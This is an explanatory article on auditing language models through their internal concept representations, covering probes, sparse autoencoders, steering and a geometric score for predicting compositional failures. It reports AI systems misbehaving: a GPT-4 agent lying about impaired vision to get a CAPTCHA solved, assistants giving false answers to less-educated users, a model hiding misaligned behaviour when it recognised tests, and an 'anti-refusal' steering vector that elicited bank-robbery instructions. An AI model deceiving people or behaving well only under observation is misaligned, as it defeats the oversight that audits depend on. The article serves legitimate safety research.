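# Auditing large language models for weaknesses through their internal concept representations

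## Concepts inside a language model and two ways of testing it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Before a developer releases one, testers look for its weaknesses, mostly by giving it inputs and judging the outputs. The developer also has access to every number the model computes between input and output, and researchers have learned to find recognisable concepts among those numbers. An auditor can therefore search inside a model for signs of where it will fail, what it conceals, or which trained behaviours would fail under pressure. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to ordinary testing.

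### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how a transformer works in terms that interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, still use. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. The stream then passes through a series of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by a layer of simple units called an MLP. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, though a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

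Attention layers carry information from one token to another. In a sentence that begins "The keys on the table", they can carry the information that "keys" is plural into the stream at "table", where the model can use it to choose between "is" and "are". After the last block, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, so a 500-token prompt yields 48,000 activations, counting one per layer. In large models, each activation can hold tens of thousands of numbers. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the matrices around it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason for any single number in an activation to mean anything by itself.

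### Concepts as directions

Directions in activation space are more promising. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction, and an activation lies further along that direction the more strongly the concept applies. One activation can lie along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation for the Matterhorn, which might extend far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

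*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives a mechanical reason to expect concepts to be directions. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for sentiment, refusal, political leaning and the latitude of places. It also lists exceptions: some models place the days of the week on a circle, and numbers on a spiral. So not every concept is a direction, and the weaker claim that some concepts are directions is true but hard to test, because almost no result could count against it.

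One experiment in their survey bears directly on auditing. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of moves from the board game Othello, then tried to read the board from its activations. A linear classifier for black against white pieces was right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when they classified pieces as "my" or "your" instead. The activations already contained the information, but represented it with a different concept from the one the researchers first tested.

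### Estimating a concept vector

Suppose an auditor wants the direction for harmful requests. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, set out the usual recipe: collect harmful and harmless prompts, record the activation of each prompt's last token at one fixed layer, and compare the groups. The simplest comparison subtracts one average from the other. With μ₁ for the average harmful activation and μ₀ for the average harmless one, the concept vector is

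v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where the double bars stand for length, so that v itself has length 1.

Take an imaginary model whose activations contain only two numbers. Three harmful prompts give (4, 3), (5, 5) and (3, 4), with an average of (4, 4). Three harmless prompts give (1, 1), (0, 0) and (2, −1), with an average of (1, 0). The difference between the averages is (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). To score a new prompt with activation (2, 3), the auditor multiplies matching entries and adds the products: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The harmful average scores 5.6 on this scale and the harmless average 0.6. With a cut-off halfway between them, at 3.1, the new prompt narrowly counts as harmful.

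The cosine measures the angle between two vectors. For vectors u and w it is (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖), where u · w again means multiplying matching entries and adding. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the imaginary model has a concept vector for role-play along (4, 3), its cosine with the harm direction is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Moving an activation one unit along the role-play direction would add 0.96 to its harm score, whether or not the request had become more harmful. Moving it along a concept vector in the direction (4, −3), which has a cosine of 0 with harm, would not change the score. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such cosines to compute compositional interference, a score that predicts how likely a model is to fail when it must combine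 concepts.

A small cosine between two concepts' directions may not show that a model separates them, because even two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened some earlier claims about how neatly models separate unrelated concepts.

The recipe also returns a vector no matter what the examples have in common. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions, so a "truth" vector from one set would have pointed towards falsehood in the other. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two sets shared a direction. Karlekar and colleagues distinguish two causes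 of such failures. The vector may have captured something that merely accompanies the concept in the examples, or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts, for instance in blunt harmful requests and in harmful requests presented as fiction. Looking for a single direction that holds in every context helps with the first problem but can worsen the second, because it discards the part of the encoding specific to each context.

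### Superposition, probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, and a language model appears to use far more concepts than that. Superposition means storing more features (properties of the input that the network represents) than the space has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates it with five features in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbours are active together, a reading along one of them gives 1.31 where it should give 1. This excess, called interference, is tolerable as long as few features are active at a time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show the limit with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active, a decoder that discards negative values recovers it exactly. If all three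 are equally active, the vectors cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from the case where none is active. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated such triangles and pentagons in very small trained networks, but cautioned that it was unclear what would generalise to real networks.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property from activations. The harm score with its cut-off is a simple probe, but the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction that stores it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give an example in which "cat" and "happy" lie along overlapping directions, yet two probes read both perfectly because the cat probe is at right angles to the happy direction and the happy probe is at right angles to the cat direction. Overlap between two concepts therefore does not by itself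 make a model confuse them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Shi and colleagues note that many properties can be read even from networks with random weights. An unsuccessful linear probe is only weak evidence that a property is absent, since a non-linear decoder may still recover it.

A probe needs a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not: it is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. From an activation h it computes feature strengths z = σ(Uh + b), most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as Dz + c, where the columns of D are the feature directions. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to keep the rebuilding error low while few features are active. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, applied SAEs to a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The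 activations had 2,048 numbers and each dictionary about ten times as many features, and the team described 1,758 features to do with pornography, politics, violence and terror. A second language model wrote the descriptions after seeing text on which a feature was active. To check a description, a model used it to predict where the feature would be active in other text. With the best of three description-writing models, the average correlation between prediction and fact was about 0.33, so a label on an SAE feature is a rough guide to what the feature responds to. (The more recent natural language autoencoder turns an activation directly into a text description and the description back into an activation.)

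Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept, then observing the output. In Levine's example, a vector steers towards the plural if adding it makes "are" more probable relative to "is". Levine also recounts a finding by Arditi and colleagues that in several chat models a single direction predicts refusal, and adding or subtracting its vector turns refusal on or off. This is evidence that the direction causes refusal, which a probe alone cannot provide. But steering is imprecise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can change between layers or languages and are rarely exactly perpendicular, so steering one concept can affect others. Marks and Tegmark used a related intervention. They ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced individual activations with those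 from the same sentence about Toronto, and measured how far the model's verdict moved from "false" towards "true". A few positions mattered, including the full stop at the end of the statement.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The weakest is that activations contain some information about it. Stronger claims are that a given type of decoder can read it accurately, that a method has found its actual direction, that the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the expected way. The strongest is that an account of the feature predicts effects that were not used to develop that account. Probes support the two weakest claims, and steering can support the claim about intervention.

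### Behavioural red-teaming and representation-level audits

Behavioural red-teaming searches for weaknesses by giving a model inputs and judging its outputs. The inputs may come from a standard test set, a person trying to provoke a bad answer, or another model that generates thousands of them. A representation-level audit uses the model's activations or weights, either alongside its outputs or instead of them. For example, an auditor can probe a model's activations for deception while it answers questions.

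The tests an auditor can run depend on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would change its output) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between, and might include some activations but not the weights. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which is information about the training data, the methods and the developer's own tests. Red-teaming needs only black-box access, whereas a representation-level audit needs at least some grey-box access. Some tests combine the two approaches, as when a tester uses gradients to construct a prompt but judges only the reply. At the start of 2024,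 Casper and colleagues found that outside audits of leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on black-box access.

### Three kinds of weakness

"Weakness" can mean at least three things, one of which is a task the model fails at. For example, Lu and colleagues suggest that a multilingual model might be prone to errors when asked in Russian about notable deaths, and that its developer would want to know this before paying for translations.

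Another weakness is fragile safety training. The model refuses a request in ordinary use but is still able to comply, and a modest intervention can make it do so. MIT News reported such a case in *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of MIT and colleagues found a representation of "anti-refusal" in a model, and when they strengthened it, the model gave instructions for robbing a bank.

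The last kind is an objective or belief that the model does not disclose. Marks and Tegmark cite research in which assistants gave more false answers after reading that the user had little education, although the assistants apparently had the correct answers. They also cite OpenAI's account of a GPT-4 agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have impaired vision. The agent had written in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

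Evidence about one of these weaknesses does not carry over to the others. Overlapping concept vectors may predict which questions a model gets wrong, but they don't indicate whether its refusals would survive steering. The bank-robbery result shows that someone who could alter the activations could make the model comply. It does not show that a user with only a text box could get the same answer, or that the model was hiding a goal. A model with a concealed objective could excel at every task in the test set, and might refuse harmful requests very reliably if refusing served that objective. A method shown to work on task failures therefore still needs to be tested on concealed objectives.

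### Four views of how to test

Some researchers would examine a model's internals before testing its outputs. The main reason, given by Casper and colleagues, is that a model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures unlike anything they thought of. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Lu and colleagues add that the geometry of a model's internal representations can indicate likely failures before anyone has written a test question, which would save much of the effort of undirected searching.

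Others would rely on behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. It requires the least from the developer, works on any type of model, and gives results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. Testing outputs also examines what could do harm directly, without depending on whether someone correctly labelled a probe "deception". However, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so the results may not match its behaviour in practice.

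That difficulty has led to a middle position, which uses a model's internals to form hypotheses and its behaviour to test them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example from Anthropic. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Producing that figure required both methods, because the vector came from inside the model and the misaligned behaviour appeared in its outputs. However, the 8% describes a model with altered activations, and it is unclear how closely that model matches the one people use.

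The last view is that neither method can guarantee that a model has no weaknesses. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founder of the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda has not given up on interpretability, and someone who holds this view can still run every available test. On this view, a clean result from a probe or a red team lowers the estimated risk but doesn't rule out weaknesses, so whoever decides on a release has to allow for some that both methods missed.

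## The case for predicting failures from the geometry of concepts

A language model may correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet give the wrong year when asked when the author of *1984* was born. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues published Adversarial Concept Search, a method for finding such failures without asking the combined question. An auditor records the model's activations for the two simpler questions and uses the angle between them to estimate how likely the model is to get the combined question wrong.

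The audit looks for failures of systematicity, the ability to recombine familiar concepts in new ways. A model that has read about black dogs and white cats should be able to handle a black cat. Developers can't test every such combination. Testing a thousand facts in ten languages, for example, means translating 10,000 questions. An auditor can score all of them for risk of failure using only a thousand fact vectors and ten language representations. The developer could then translate the highest-scoring questions first, though how much translation this saves depends on how well the scores predict failures.

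### Why overlapping directions might cause errors

Superposition need not cause any errors. Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements. Suppose a model uses m features, with strengths z, and at most k of them are active at once. The activation is Az, a list of d numbers, where each column of A is the direction of one feature. If k is small enough and A meets fairly mild conditions, a decoder that knows A can recover z exactly, even though d is much smaller than m and many directions overlap. The "cat" and "happy" example from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng illustrates a similar point about linear probes.

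Noise changes this, because a probe that separates two similar vectors also amplifies noise. Two vectors of length 1 might have a cosine of 0.96, like the imaginary model's vectors for harm and role-play. A probe that reads harm without picking up role-play has to lie at right angles to the role-play vector. The harm vector's component in that direction is only 0.28, so the probe has to multiply it by 1/0.28, or about 3.6, to give a reading of 1. It multiplies any noise in that direction by 3.6 too. If the two vectors were at right angles, the multiplier would be 1.

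Lu and colleagues propose that real models are in the noisy case, and call the hypothesis lossy superposition: the model packs in more features than it can cleanly separate again, so features that are active together can corrupt one another. The usual measure of this danger is coherence, the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two feature directions. Coherence is a single number for the whole model, so it can't rank one question above another. The team therefore restricts it to the salient features S of one scenario, meaning those that are active or relevant in it, and uses the local cumulative coherence

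α(S) = max over i of Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over every j in S other than i

where aᵢ is the direction of feature i. For each feature, this adds up its overlap with all the others. The largest total is α(S).

A theorem by Adcock and colleagues links overlap to errors. If the noise is no larger than η and d is at least on the order of α(S) log²(m/ε), then with probability 1 − ε the recovery error is at most (c₁ + c₂√k)η for some constants c₁ and c₂. The number of dimensions the guarantee requires therefore grows with the cumulative coherence α(S). A trained model has a fixed number of dimensions, so the combinations with the most overlap are the first to lose the guarantee. This is a reason to rank combinations by overlap, but a model can still succeed without the guarantee, so experiments are needed to show whether the ranking predicts failures.

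The paper also considers a model whose later layers decode linearly. Good probes then exist, but the model may have learned slightly different ones. If each probe is off by at most η, the extra error is at most ηk‖A‖, where ‖A‖ measures how much the active directions can reinforce one another. For two features of length 1, ‖A‖ is √(1 + |cos|), where cos is the cosine of the angle between their directions. It rises from 1 when the directions are at right angles to about 1.41 when they coincide. The bound for a pair therefore grows by at most 41%, so this version of the argument gives little reason to expect a large effect.

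### Computing the score

Compositional interference is cumulative coherence divided by the number of salient features:

CI(C) = max over i of (1/|S|) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, again summing over every j other than i

Here C is the set of concepts in the scenario and |S| is the number of features that represent them. The division keeps a scenario from scoring higher just because it involves more features.

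If a scenario has three features, with a cosine of 0.1 between features 1 and 2, 0.2 between 1 and 3, and 0.7 between 2 and 3, then adding each feature's cosines with the other two gives totals of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Dividing the largest total by the number of features gives a CI of 0.3. If the cosines were instead 0.03 between 1 and 2, 0.02 between 1 and 3, and 0.05 between 2 and 3, the totals would be 0.05, 0.08 and 0.07, and CI would be about 0.03. With only two features, CI is half the cosine, so ranking pairs by CI is the same as ranking them by angle.

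The formula ignores signs, so a cosine of −0.7 counts as much as one of 0.7. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can also help, because features that often occur together may support each other's recovery. CI does not distinguish this constructive interference from the harmful kind.

An auditor also needs the directions of the model's features. Nobody knows the true ones, so the team estimated them from examples that each contain one concept. They used the last token's activation as the vector for a factual question. A single vector would be too crude for a language, so they collected activations from 8,000 samples of text in that language and kept the perpendicular directions that accounted for 99% of the variation. CI depends on the fact vector's average overlap with those directions.

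Raw activations give misleading angles because prompts of the same type share a large component unrelated to the concepts being compared. Suppose two birth-year prompts give activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and the average over all birth-year prompts is (10, 0, 0). The raw cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, almost entirely because both prompts ask for a birth year. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. This step, called cluster-centring, makes scores comparable between different types of prompt.

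On two-hop questions like the one about Orwell, the correlation between CI and a correct answer was −0.21 with centring and +0.18 without it. Within any one pairing of prompt types, a higher raw score still went with more failures. But the pairings differed in their typical scores and difficulty, so pooling them reversed the trend, a case of Simpson's paradox. Lu and colleagues identified the groups for their main model by inspecting a plot of the activations, and used an automatic clustering method for later models. An auditor who grouped the prompts badly could test the safest combinations first.

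### Small models trained from scratch

SCAN is an artificial language in which commands such as "jump twice" stand for sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained 24 small transformers on it, with residual streams of 8, 12, 32 or 64 numbers and training sets that covered between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. Every training set had 100,000 examples, so lower coverage meant fewer distinct commands, each repeated more often. Accuracy on the test commands ranged from 17% for the smallest model at the lowest coverage to 99.9% for the largest at the highest. Higher coverage also brought the directions for the individual words closer to right angles with one another.

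The main measure of success is the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC. If an auditor inspects examples in order, starting from the highest CI, precision is the share of inspected examples that are failures, and recall is the share of all failures found so far. PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the model's failure rate.

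CI beat a random ranking in all eleven SCAN settings for which the team gives figures, but the margin varied widely. The 64-dimensional model trained at 16% coverage failed on only 1.5% of commands, and CI scored 0.076, about five times the random score. The 12-dimensional model at 4% coverage failed on 30%, and CI scored 0.46. For the 8-dimensional model at 16% coverage, CI scored 0.26 and a random ranking scored 0.23, a difference that would hardly help anyone choose what to test.

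Longer commands are harder and contain more concepts, so CI might simply have measured length. The trend mostly held among commands with the same number of concepts, but it was weaker for the shortest ones, where many failures were of another kind, such as jumping three times for "jump twice". The team also compared CI with how often the concepts appeared in training, separately and together. CI had the strongest correlation with correctness in 11 of 13 settings, although its correlations were modest, between −0.04 and −0.28.

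The team also tested whether CI captures anything about a particular model beyond its training data. They took 75 models trained on identical data from different random starting points and ranked each model's test commands by its own CI scores and by those of each other model. On average, a model's own scores predicted its failures better than the scores of about 41 of the other 74 models, compared with 37 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small. In this setting, most of what CI picked up was common to all models trained on the same data, so an auditor could have predicted a model's failures nearly as well from another model's scores.

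### Two-hop questions and facts in other languages

The two-hop experiments used 26 sets of questions. Most had the form of the Orwell example, and some were deliberately unusual, such as asking for double an artist's birth year. Lu and colleagues kept only cases in which the model answered both component questions correctly, so that a wrong answer to the combined question reflected a failure to combine the two answers. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, failed on 78% of these cases.

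In the multilingual experiments, the team paired the activation for an English prompt such as "the capital of Spain is" with the directions for a language, and used CI to predict whether the model would recall the fact in that language. Researchers have found evidence that models often answer such a prompt by mapping it to a language-independent form, retrieving the answer and then translating it. If so, recalling a fact in Dutch also requires a combination, of the fact and the language. The rankings compare facts within one language, so the results don't merely reflect that some languages are harder than others.

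The last column below gives the share of the distance between a random ranking and a perfect one that CI covered.

| Task | Model | Random ranking | CI ranking | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | 41% |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | 23% |
| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | 24% |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 | 26% |
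| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 | 20% |
| Facts in Russian | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.400 | 0.575 | 29% |
| Facts in Japanese | Llama-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.412 | 2% |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 | −1% |

CI beat the random ranking in all ten languages on Llama-3.2-3B, and in 19 of 20 cases across Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, 18 of them statistically significant. The exception was Chinese on Qwen. Alibaba trained that model on a lot of Chinese text, and Lu and colleagues suggest that it may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese, in which case the angle between an English fact and the Chinese language would not affect the answer. This is plausible but untested, and an auditor would want to know in advance which languages a model handles this way.

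CI correlates most strongly with accuracy when two-hop questions are sorted into groups by CI and each group's score is compared with its accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B this gave r = −0.855, and the relationship was about as strong for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. But averaging over a group removes most of the variation between individual questions, and the question-by-question correlations were −0.21, −0.15 and −0.21. CI is therefore a good guide to which large groups of questions a model will do worse on, but a poor guide to any single question. For OLMo and Qwen, the trend also broke down slightly, possibly because of constructive interference, within roughly the top 10% of the ranking, which is where an auditor with a small budget would look.

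A developer might prefer to know which whole topics are risky, such as national capitals in Japanese, but the evidence for predicting this is weaker. Across sets of two-hop questions, CI correlated with average accuracy at −0.61 for Llama-3.2-3B, but the correlations for OLMo and Qwen were not statistically significant. Across twenty topics in each of ten languages, the relationship on held-out facts was significant in five languages. It was strongest in Ukrainian, at −0.68, and close to zero in Russian, the language of the notable-deaths example, at −0.07.

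### Similar errors in models that see

Models that take images as well as text make a comparable mistake, called a binding error. For example, a model shown a blue square and a red circle may report a blue circle. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied this in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, using versions with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. They made a concept vector for each combination of six colours and six shapes by averaging activations from images of a single object. Then they showed the models scenes with 2 to 40 objects and asked whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present.

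The models were less accurate in scenes where the object most similar to the target was closer to it in activation space. Across groups of scenes, the correlation between this closeness and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. The errors were missed targets in the first case and false reports of a target in the second.

These correlations are less surprising than they look. In all three models, the similarity between two objects' vectors depended mainly on whether the objects shared a colour or a shape. Psychologists have known for decades that people searching in a hurry confuse objects that share features, so a tester without access to the activations could have guessed which scenes would be hard. Crowded scenes are also both harder to search and more likely to contain a close match.

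In a second task, the models had to pick which of several coloured squares was most like a given colour. Similarity between concept vectors, taken from the models' activations, correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on a standard colour wheel. But the two measures were about equally good at predicting which square a model would choose.

Savietto and colleagues also checked that their vectors affect how the models describe images. In tests on photographs, they replaced the vector for an object's true colour with the vector for another colour, so that a model shown a red rose would describe a blue one. This worked in 85 to 96% of attempts with averaged vectors. With vectors from ordinary trained probes, it worked in under 4% on two of the three models, although the probes had learned to detect the same colours. An auditor who computed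 angles between probe directions could therefore be measuring something the model hardly uses.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the cause of the errors. (The two papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent.) The researchers compared the activations of Qwen2.5-VL with two idealised patterns. In one, the model represents each object using reusable parts for colour and shape, so the representations of objects that share a part overlap. In the other, every combination has its own code. The activations matched the reusable pattern better, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.63, and the model's attention went mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target. The researchers then trained models to write down the coordinates of objects one at a time before answering, and the binding errors disappeared.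 This would be expected if the errors came from handling objects with overlapping representations all at once, but it isn't proof, because training changes more than one thing about a model.

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure during steering. Activating two sets of visual features together, such as those for counting and spatial relations, made the model's performance collapse. The paper proposes that this happens because the features' directions are not at right angles, with a cosine of about −0.33. But it also suggests that the combined push may have moved the activations into a region that no ordinary image would produce. In that case, the collapse might be of little use for predicting how the model fails without steering.

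This evidence supports the general idea that overlap causes confusion, but it does not directly confirm the claim behind CI, because CI compares the concepts within a single question, whereas the image studies compare whole objects that compete within a scene. Binding errors also occurred in the image models even though colour and shape vary along largely separate directions, which is the arrangement that CI treats as safe. A direct test would vary only the angle between two concepts in a model and measure the effect on the error rate.

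### What the predictions depend on

Adversarial Concept Search still requires some testing. The angle between two concepts differs from layer to layer, and Lu and colleagues chose the layer that best predicted failures on a validation set, 10% of the examples, for which they had run the model on the combined questions. The other 90% is a fair test, but an auditor applying the method to a new task would first have to write, run and mark some combined questions from that task. Using a middle layer by default might avoid this, since the best layer for Llama-3.2-3B was near the middle on both tasks. For two-hop questions on Qwen2.5-14B, however, the best layer was 37 of 48.

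The two-hop experiments also exclude every case in which the model got a component question wrong. That is the right choice for studying how models combine facts, but a developer cares about all the errors, and some of the excluded ones may also have an internal cause. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took activations from one language model, rotated and rescaled them, and inserted them into another. This recovered 18% of the facts that the second model stored but failed to recall. A model can therefore miss a fact because it represents the question badly, even when its weights contain the answer. CI only compares concepts with each other, so it cannot detect that one of them is badly represented.

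The experiments on large models do not show whether overlap causes the errors. The obscurity of some people and places might cause both the overlap in their representations and the wrong answers about them. On SCAN, the team could rule out simple versions of this explanation by counting the training data. Usually only the developers of a large language model can do that, and the team did not do so here. The cause may not matter for choosing what to test, but it matters a good deal to a developer who hopes to fix the errors by pushing concept vectors apart.

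A more basic objection comes from *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), which constructs a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. A cosine ignores length, so it cannot distinguish these four uses. Hewitt also constructed two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third, so the angle between two directions need not reveal how the model will combine them. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they show what is possible in activation space, not how often it happens with ordinary prompts. CI can still work as a rule of thumb, because it only needs to rank failures better than chance, but the theory behind it assumes more linearity than Hewitt thinks safe.

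Accidental interference between concepts seems to be rare inside individual neurons, the simple units in a model's MLP layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Interference between whole directions could still be common, since each direction draws on many neurons and the concepts in a two-hop question are often related.

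The most serious limitation may be the choice of models. The largest language model in the experiments has 14 billion parameters, and every model had to answer immediately. Today's leading models are far more capable and can write out intermediate steps. A model that writes "George Orwell" before looking for a birth year splits a two-hop question into two simple ones, and the experiments included only cases in which the model could answer both. Training image models to point at one object at a time similarly reduced binding errors. CI might therefore predict few of the failures of a model that reasons in writing, or predict them only when the model answers without doing so, but nobody has yet reported testing this.

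An auditor also has to list the concepts before computing any angles, so the method cannot flag a combination that includes an unlisted concept.

Finally, these are errors of competence, not safety failures. Overlap between a refusal direction and the directions for a language might predict weaker refusals in that language, but that needs its own test. The nearest evidence on security comes from much smaller networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that interference is enough to let an attacker change a classifier's answer by slightly altering its input, but that classifiers can be vulnerable without it.

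## The case for measuring and amplifying named concepts

Adversarial Concept Search looks for errors of competence. An auditor concerned mainly with safety can instead list concepts such as deception, conspiracy theories and refusal, locate each one in the model, and strengthen or weaken it to see how the model's behaviour changes. In February 2026 Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin published a method for doing this in *Science*. They located and steered 512 concepts in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that each concept took less than a minute on one data-centre processor and fewer than 500 training examples.

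At that speed, an auditor with 200 concerns could check them all in a few hours. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that searching a model without naming a concept first is like fishing with a big net and then sorting through the catch, whereas this method uses bait for one species. But the auditor has to think of each concept first. The 512 concepts were fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), moods, kinds of expert, personas such as Ada Lovelace, and fondness for particular places. Few of these would worry an auditor, so the number is better evidence of the method's range than of how many weaknesses it can find.

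### From labelled prompts to a concept vector

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the *Science* paper, sets out the method in detail. The auditor begins with prompts labelled 1 if they involve the concept and 0 if they don't. For a fear of marriage, the prompts labelled 1 tell the model to play someone with that fear, then ask for its thoughts on a common saying. The prompts labelled 0 only ask about a saying. The auditor records one token's activation at every layer and trains a separate predictor of the label for each layer.

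The predictor is a recursive feature machine (RFM), which judges a new activation by its similarity to the training activations. The similarity of two activations x and z is

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / s)

where s is a constant and the matrix M sets how much each kind of difference counts. At first M is the identity matrix, which makes the square root the ordinary distance between x and z. The predictor is f(z) = Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ), with one weight αᵢ for each training prompt, and fitting it means finding weights that reproduce the labels.

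The method then finds which directions the predictor relies on. At each training activation, the gradient g points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The outer product ggᵀ is a matrix containing the product of every pair of numbers in g. The method averages these matrices over all the training prompts to get the average gradient outer product, replaces M with it, and fits the predictor again.

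Suppose a model's activations have two numbers each, and the gradients of f at two prompts are (2, 1) and (−1, −2). The average of their outer products is a matrix with 2.5 in both diagonal positions and 2 in the other two. In the next round, two activations that differ by (1, 1) count as 3 apart and two that differ by (1, −1) count as 1 apart, although the ordinary distance is 1.41 in both cases. After a set number of rounds, the concept vector is the matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction along which f changes most. Here it is (0.71, 0.71). A plain average of the gradients would be (0.5, −0.5), at right angles to the concept vector, because f rises along (1, 1) at one prompt and falls along it at the other. Taking outer products removes that difference in sign, so the auditor still has to check which way along the vector strengthens the concept.

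To steer a model, the auditor adds a multiple of each layer's vector to the activations of every token at that layer. The added complexity of RFM helps with some concepts more than others. In tests that steered two models from repeating a Python program to rewriting it in JavaScript, a GPT-4o judge rated RFM steering highest, while steering with vectors from principal component analysis, a simpler method, never produced a valid program. For translation between human languages, all the methods tested worked about equally well.

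Nobody fully understands why directions learned for detecting a concept also work for steering. The RFM learns to tell two kinds of text apart, but a direction that separates English from Chinese would not necessarily turn an English answer into a Chinese one. Beaglehole and colleagues call the connection between detecting and steering a fundamental open question.

### Monitoring with concept vectors and judging text

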